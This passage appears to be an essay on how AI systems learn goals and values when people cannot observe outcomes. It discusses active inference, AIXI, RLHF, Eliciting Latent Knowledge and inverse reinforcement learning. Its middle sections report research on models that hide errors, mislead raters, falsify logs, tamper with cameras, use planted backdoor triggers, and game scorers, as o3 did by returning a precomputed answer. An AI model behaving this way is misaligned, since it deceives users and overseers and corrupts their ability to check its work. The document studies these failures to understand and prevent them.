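*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, describes an agent's preferences without a utility function. As Levine sets it out, the agent has a *goal distribution*, *g*, which gives a probability to each observation according to how much the agent would like to receive it. If a creature's goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C, the creature finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The agent gives each plan a score, and lower scores are better:

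score = expected surprise − expected information

The surprise of an observation *x* is −ln *g*(*x*). The information is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world from its observations.

Minimising the surprise is the same as maximising a utility function, ln *g*(*x*), that depends only on what the agent observes. Such a function could represent the brother's preferences but not the donor's. Levine contrasts it with an ordinary utility function, which can assign values to whole courses of events, including their hidden states.

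The information term gives an active-inference agent some protection against delusion. Suppose a colony near enough to report back has a 0.7 chance of flourishing. The agent can listen to a radio that accurately reports how the colony is doing, or to a recording that always reports good news.

| | Surprise | Information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest radio, if *g*(good news) = 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
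| Recording, if *g*(good news) = 0.8 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Honest radio, if *g*(good news) = 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Recording, if *g*(good news) = 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

The agent chooses the honest radio when *g* gives good news a probability of 0.8, but the recording when the probability is 0.9. Curiosity leads it to the honest radio only if its preference for good news is not too strong. There is no honest radio for a colony beyond the horizon, so the agent has no information about the colony to seek.

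A designer could instead define the goal distribution over hidden states. The agent's goal would then be about the colony itself, but the agent would need some initial belief about how each plan would affect the settlers.

### Two models that predict the same observations

That initial belief can by itself determine a machine's choice. Suppose a machine is loading a ship for a world beyond the horizon, and its goal is for the settlers to have enough to eat. It can pack either wheat or rice. Only wheat will grow there according to model A, and only rice according to model B. Both models make the same predictions about everything that anyone at home will ever observe, whatever the machine does.

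When the machine receives new data, it updates the odds between the models by Bayes's rule:

new odds = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

The two models give any data the same probability, so the odds between them never change. Suppose the machine weights models as Hibbard's agent does, halving a model's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. If A's program is three bits shorter than B's, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of A, and the machine packs wheat. In another programming language, B's program might be three bits shorter, and a machine that used that language would pack rice. The choice of language matters less as data accumulate if models make different predictions, but A and B make the same ones, so its effect here is permanent.

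Suppose the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of wheat, but rice would feed ten times as many people if it grew. A machine that averages over both models values wheat at 8/9 and rice at 10/9, so it packs rice. Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable model, so it treats rice as certain to fail and packs wheat.

Data about nearby worlds can help, but only because of what the machine believed beforehand. Suppose it starts with these probabilities:

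| | Wheat grows on the distant world | Wheat fails on the distant world |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat grows on nearby worlds | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Wheat fails on nearby worlds | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The machine at first gives wheat a 0.5 chance of growing on the distant world. News that wheat grows on nearby worlds rules out the bottom row and raises the chance to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. But the news leaves the odds between the two possibilities in the top row at 4 to 1. It changes the machine's estimate for the distant world only because the machine's prior already made distant worlds likely to resemble nearby ones. The donor relies on the same expectation when she bases her estimate on nearby colonies. Yudkowsky's belief that the ship survives also depends on a prior, one that favours laws without exceptions.

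Verificationists can claim some support from this. Experience cannot correct a machine whose initial beliefs favour the wrong crop, and Kosoy's guarantee of learning requires the sort of link to observation that verificationists ask for. We can even rewrite the machine's goal without mentioning the settlers, by averaging the value of the hidden outcomes for each history, using the machine's own probabilities. The result is a utility function over histories in which "I packed wheat" has a high value, and a machine that maximised it would make the same choices.

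But the value of "I packed wheat" comes from an estimate of whether the settlers will eat, and it would change if the machine had different initial beliefs. The rewriting preserves expected utility but, as Kosoy points out, not regret, because regret compares the machine with one that knows the truth. If model B is correct, a machine that packs wheat has failed at its original goal, even though packing wheat has high utility under its rewritten utility function.

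*This Territory Does Not Exist* could be used to argue that such a machine pursues only a number in its model, and Hibbard himself notes that his agent's utility refers to the variable in its model, not the one in the environment. But two machines that make identical predictions can still pack different crops, and the settlers will find out which machine was right.

Sometimes models that make the same predictions can't differ so freely about what is hidden. Levine describes work by Wentworth and Lorell on *natural latents* that gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two such models must translate into each other. If the variable a machine values met those conditions, it would matter much less which model the machine used. The distant harvest presumably doesn't meet them, because nothing anyone sees at home depends on it.

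As with the donor and her sister, a machine's choice alone doesn't show which beliefs and goals led to it. A machine that packs wheat may accept model A and want the settlers to eat, or accept model B and want them to starve.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

The best-known theoretical model of an ideal learning agent is Hutter's *AIXI*, which assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could produce, with more weight for shorter programs. AIXI maximises reward, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend it to other utility functions over histories in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They encounter an old problem because some of the programs predict observations for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all.

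The agent's probabilities for what it will see next may therefore add up to less than 1. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance, because a program that has stopped predicting may just be an incomplete hypothesis. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

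If it means death, the designer has to decide how much a history that ends is worth. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the history before giving any reward. Rewards on the first step are multiplied by 1/2, on the second by 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Taking the risk once and then playing safe is worth 0.75. But suppose that, as with Kosoy's bodyguard, ending on the first step would save somebody's life, and the designer gives that a value of 1. Taking the risk once is then worth 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25, which is more than playing safe, so the agent would risk its existence for a result it could never observe.

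If the missing probability means ignorance, the agent considers every way of dividing it among possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with a *Choquet integral*, which in effect gives the missing probability to the worst continuation. They show that the standard formula for an agent that collects rewards is a special case of this, and that it is somewhat easier to compute than the general version of the death interpretation. But the death interpretation allows some preferences that the Choquet integral can't express. A designer who wants the end of a history to be worth more than its worst continuation, as the bodyguard's designer might, has to treat the missing probability as death.

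Wyeth and Hutter define utility functions over actions and observations, so these functions can represent a concern for the distant settlers only in its rewritten form. The designer of a machine with that concern would have to decide in advance how likely each crop is to grow and include those probabilities in the utility function.

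## Learning values from people who cannot check the result

Developers train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, without writing out a utility function for it. They first train it to predict text, and then usually adjust it by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

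A rater can judge a model's work only by what she observes. Suppose a model reports that it has tested some software. If she sees the report but not the test, she will rate a false report as highly as a true one. She may care only about whether the software works, which is a state of the world, but her rating depends on whether she believes it works.

### When hiding a failure pays

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a machine learns from such ratings. They start from a standard model of choice. If two courses of events, A and B, are worth G(A) and G(B) to a rater, she prefers A with probability

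1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

where β measures how reliably she picks the better one. When β is 1, she picks something worth 2 more about 88 per cent of the time. From enough of her choices we can work backwards to every difference in value, and a machine that knows those differences can choose well.

When a person compares two examples of a machine's behavior but sees only part of what happened, she compares their average values over everything she thinks may have happened, given what she saw. Ordinary training treats these averages as the true values, so the machine learns to do whatever looks best to her.

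In the main example, an assistant has installed drivers for a graphics card, and the user values this at 1. The assistant can stop there or go on to install CUDA, a package that lets other programs use the card. Success raises the total to 11, and failure lowers it to −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user dislikes having failures hidden from her. She sees only a log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant either stopped or hid a failure.

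Lang and colleagues do not specify the probabilities. Suppose the installation works one time in five, and a user who sees the short log assigns a probability of 0.25 to a hidden failure. The short log's expected value to her is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−5) = −0.5.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −0.5 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | −1 | −1 |
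| Try CUDA and hide any error | 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × (−5) = −1.8 | 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 1.8 |

Stopping is really the best choice and hiding errors the worst, but training on her ratings produces an assistant that hides errors.

More suspicion doesn't solve the problem. If she assigns a probability of 0.9 to a hidden failure, the short log is worth −4.4 to her. Hiding errors then looks worse than logging them (−1.32 against −1), but stopping looks worst. The assistant will therefore attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding errors.

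Lang and colleagues call hiding errors *deceptive inflation*, which means looking better by making the rater overestimate more. *Overjustification* means doing worse in order to stop the rater underestimating. They compare overjustification to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next step. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, and the best behaviour doesn't get the best ratings, then the behaviour that does must involve at least one of these faults.

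An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would not be misled on average, but with that knowledge they would have little need for the log.

### Answers that convince without being right

The proof is about an idealised rater, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real ones in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to questions about long passages, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The experimenters knew which answers and programs were right because other people had read the passages without a time limit and each program came with thorough tests.

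The raters judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it changed the raters' verdicts:

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading: judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
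| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters still made an effort, spending their full three minutes on the passages and slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's. After training, the model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the thorough set. The earlier model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3 per cent of the thorough set.

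The programming result is less surprising than the others, since the reward came from the two easiest tests rather than from people. The models were also small (about seven billion parameters). Raters with an hour per passage would presumably have caught more errors. But the reading results came from ordinary human preferences, and nobody had designed the training to mislead.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning. Some copies were given the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty, and others were given the reverse. The early version broke promises and falsified logs at similar rates whichever belief it had, but the late version's rates differed much more. This suggests that further training can make a model's honesty depend on what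 it expects a grader to reward, though it doesn't show that any rater was fooled. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies Lang and colleagues' analysis to evaluators who lack the time to review everything an agent did, and looks for ways to reduce the deception.

### Crediting a rating to what the rater believed

If a rater praises a robot because she thinks it has picked up a ball, when its hand is only in front of the ball, her praise still shows that she likes the ball being picked up. A machine with an accurate model of her beliefs could treat her rating as approval of picking up the ball rather than of what the robot actually did.

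Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. Ordinary training produced poor behaviour in all four. When they gave the training procedure the rater's exact beliefs, it produced the best behaviour in three.

In the remaining case, her ratings didn't contain enough information to determine her values. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so she can rate only the average of the two possibilities. If she thinks they are equally likely, her rating of 11 fits a value of 11 for each, but it fits equally well a value of 1,011 for a success when the assistant hides errors and −989 when it doesn't. A machine that adopted the second pair of values would always hide errors, and no further rating from her could correct it.

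Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, simplify the idea by assuming that a rater thinks in *features*, such as "it picked up the ball" and "it crushed the ball", since nobody forms beliefs about every detail of what a machine did. Her rating is the sum of the features' values, each multiplied by how strongly she believes the feature is present. Suppose she rates one video 5 when she believes the robot picked up the ball, and another 2 when she believes it picked up the ball and crushed it. Crushing the ball is then worth −3 to her, and we can subtract 3 whenever a ball is crushed, even if she doesn't notice.

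This works only if her beliefs are varied enough. If no video ever makes her think that a ball has been crushed, her ratings don't determine the value she places on crushing. Lang and Forré prove that they can recover her values if her beliefs about the observations, taken together, cover the combinations of features that can occur. She can be wrong about individual videos, but she has to notice each kind of problem sometimes.

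Lang and Forré allow the observations to be simulations meant to probe someone's opinions, which could help us learn the donor's values. We could show her accounts of colonies that thrive and colonies that starve, ask her to rate them, and apply the resulting values to a colony she can't observe. We would be assuming that she cares about a real famine in the same way she cares about one in a story.

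In practice nobody has a list of the rater's features. Lang and Forré propose instead using the internal workings of a large AI model to represent both what happened and what the rater believes. To represent her beliefs, they would prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might miss the same things she does. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they didn't test it. A model that imitates a confused person in its answers may still represent the facts correctly internally. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) addresses cases where the learning system must also estimate the hidden state, using an imperfect model of how the world changes.

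### The diamond in the vault

Asking the machine what happened would be simpler, but in December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published a report on why this is hard. The problem it describes, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is now a standard one.

In a thought experiment, an AI system controls the locks and alarms of a vault that protects a diamond, and cameras film the inside. A model predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions that lead to footage of a safe diamond. Some of those actions might put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera. To predict the footage correctly, the model may need to represent this tampering, which the footage does not show.

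We could train a *reporter*, a program that reads the model's internal state and answers "Is the diamond there?" People would supply the correct answers in cases they can check. But two different reporters would give those answers: one that translates what the model represents about the diamond, and one that predicts what a person watching the footage would say. They disagree only when such a person would be wrong, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer. The training data therefore can't distinguish them, just as data can't distinguish two models that make the same predictions but recommend different crops for a distant world.

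One suggestion is to keep an extra sensor's readings out of training. A reporter that has learned to output what people would conclude from the cameras may then contradict those readings.

ARC took another approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In normal cases, the model predicts footage of a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If we could identify that reason inside the model, we could raise an alarm whenever the model predicted the same footage for some other reason. We would not need any labeled examples of tampering. But unusual reasons are not always bad, so some alarms would be false.

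Experiments have had mixed results. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the question. Simple *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal state, could often recover the right answer anyway. The probes did less well on questions harder than those they were trained on. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their programming model, which had become misleading through RLHF. It did little better than chance at detecting bad code, but it was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs. Perhaps the probe failed because the RLHF model didn't represent its programs as wrong.

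In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. Auditors could often guess the secret, for example by writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The researchers could check the guesses because they had planted the secrets themselves. A method that finds planted secrets may still miss knowledge that a model acquired in some other way.

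Even a perfect reporter could tell the donor only what a machine represents. No machine at home will have the result of the harvest, but one may have an estimate. The donor would want that estimate rather than the figure most likely to please her.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can sometimes do without raters. A program can compare the answer to a mathematical problem with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests, and the reward depends on the result. This is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model of January 2025. It avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero because it had found that a model in training could learn to exploit them.

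Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that it helps to train models on whether answers are actually correct. Models trained this way gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

However, a program checks only what someone wrote it to check. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, described a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer, and o3 found and returned that answer. It received an excellent score without writing any faster code.

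Many goals have no answer key, so some researchers use AI models to grade the answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had an AI judge mark answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek trained a second model to grade the proofs. This grader could earn its reward by giving the right mark while inventing faults to justify it, so DeepSeek added a check on whether the faults were real.

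These methods replace one hard judgement with several easier ones, but the judge still sees only what is written. It could assess whether a plan for the colony puts enough seed on the ship for two bad harvests, but not how the harvests turn out. That may be enough for the donor, since she makes all her decisions before the launch and no one at home can verify more than whether the plan is sound.

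### What behaviour leaves open

A machine might also learn what people want by watching them, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method usually assumes that people already act more or less in their own interests. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can conclude about someone who is still learning, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers.

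Suppose we know only that the viewer's mistakes become negligible on average. The observer can then find the best action almost as fast as the viewer does, by predicting that whatever the viewer did last is best. But no method is guaranteed to find how much the other actions are worth. A viewer who values thrillers at 10, comedies at 9 and westerns at 0 may end up watching only thrillers, and so may a viewer who values comedies at 1 and the other two the same.

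A viewer who chooses less consistently reveals more. Suppose the viewer is only more likely to choose better films, according to a formula like the one for raters, with β equal to 1. If the viewer watches thrillers about 67 per cent of the time, comedies 24 per cent and westerns 9 per cent, then thrillers are worth about 1 more than comedies, and comedies about 1 more than westerns. This inference works only if we know β and the viewer's own estimates become accurate over time.

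Both results concern actions that people take and whose rewards they experience, but nobody learns by trial and error how much they value a colony that never reports back.

A more basic difficulty, according to the LessWrong post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, is that behaviour doesn't determine preferences even if we can predict it perfectly. The same actions fit a person who competently pursues happiness and a person who wants misery but is very bad at getting it. The post argues that choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two can be about equally simple. People rarely notice the problem because they instinctively interpret each other in much the same way. A machine without that instinct could predict everything we do and still conclude that we are fully rational, even when we make mistakes.

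A commenter replies that he really does prefer a happy life to one of agony, and that anyone who denies this is wrong about a fact. He thinks the post shows only that many different functions can represent his preferences, just as many scales can represent temperature. The author answers that our shared way of interpreting each other is good enough for human purposes, but that somebody would have to build it into a machine. They may disagree less than it seems, because even if there is a fact about what the commenter prefers, a machine that starts without assumptions about people can't infer it from his actions alone.

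What people say is therefore often the only direct evidence of how they value states they will never see. Survey answers can be inflated or insensitive to scale, but they can at least mention the settlers. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx points out that people care about much more than their actions can show. He thinks a machine can predict the rest because values have a rational structure, so some can be inferred from others as well as from behaviour.

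Suppose the donor supports a hospital because she wants sick people to recover. A machine with this information could predict that she would want the settlers to have medicine. Her brother may support the same hospital because he enjoys the annual dinner, and the machine should predict nothing about the settlers from that. The inference depends on correctly identifying why each of them gave. Asking them is the simplest way to find out.

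### A box of letters

A dying woman leaves a box of letters to an AI system that will manage her estate. She asks it to keep them and never let anyone read them. She won't be able to check, and her heirs wouldn't notice if someone opened the box and carefully resealed it.

The system could do exactly what she said. It would not need a theory about her motives, so it couldn't attribute a reason to her that she never had and break the promise on that basis. But her words leave much unsettled, such as whether a restorer may dry the open pages if the house floods, or whether a machine "reads" a letter when it scans the paper for mould.

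While she is alive, the system could ask why she made the request. Perhaps she is protecting a friend whose secret is in the letters, and wouldn't mind if people read them once the friend had died. Or perhaps she wants nobody ever to read them. The system could ask questions that distinguish these wishes. Would she mind a historian reading the letters in two hundred years? If the box couldn't be kept safe, would she want the letters burned? Would it be all right if someone read them, as long as she died believing nobody would? If she says yes to the last question, she wants only to be assured that nobody will read them.

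Asking has risks too. A question can put an idea into her head, and a system trained on people's approval might steer her towards a wish that is easy to satisfy.

Another design gives the system an observable goal, such as an unbroken seal. Checking the seal is a sensible way to monitor a human caretaker, who may not know how to forge one. As a training target for a capable machine, the seal has the same fault as the software log, because it rewards resealing the box as much as leaving it shut. Inspections help only as far as they can detect a breach. If reading the letters would gain the system 2 units on some other task, and inspectors would find out one time in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 20 to deter it. If inspectors could never find out, no penalty would be large enough, and the letters would be safe only if the system's goal were about the letters themselves.

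The system could also keep track of its uncertainty about what she meant. Suppose that it never asked, and that years later her granddaughter's doctor wants to know whether the letters mention a hereditary illness. The system gives a probability of 0.6 to "she was protecting her friend" and 0.4 to "she wanted nobody to read them ever". Letting the doctor look would do the granddaughter 5 units of good. It would count against the woman's wish by 1 unit in the first case and by 20 in the second. Opening the box is then worth

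0.6 × (5 − 1) + 0.4 × (5 − 20) = 2.4 − 6 = −3.6

so the system should leave it shut, and should go on doing so unless the first probability rises above about 0.79. If it had asked her in time, it would have opened the box in the first case and kept it shut in the second, which is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. That is what one question would have been worth, and after her death nobody can ask it.

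Using 20 assumes that going against her wish still matters when she can no longer feel anything. Someone who accepts the experience requirement would use 0 instead, and with that number the system would open the box. She would want to know which view the system takes before handing over the letters.

For a request like hers, it seems safest for the system to ask her questions early, follow her wording where her answers don't cover a case, and use the seal as an alarm rather than a training signal. The system should tell the heirs about its doubts instead of quietly acting on them.

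Training a system to report its doubts honestly may be hard, however. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of language models playing a game with hidden information, cites earlier evidence that reward models score confident wording higher whatever the quality of the answer. An heir who asks whether anyone has opened the box may likewise prefer a plain "no" to "probably not, but I can't account for the week of the flood." Developers could instead set up test boxes, secretly open some of them, and reward the system for stating probabilities that match the truth. They would then have to assume that a system that reports its doubts accurately about test boxes will do the same about a box nobody will ever check.
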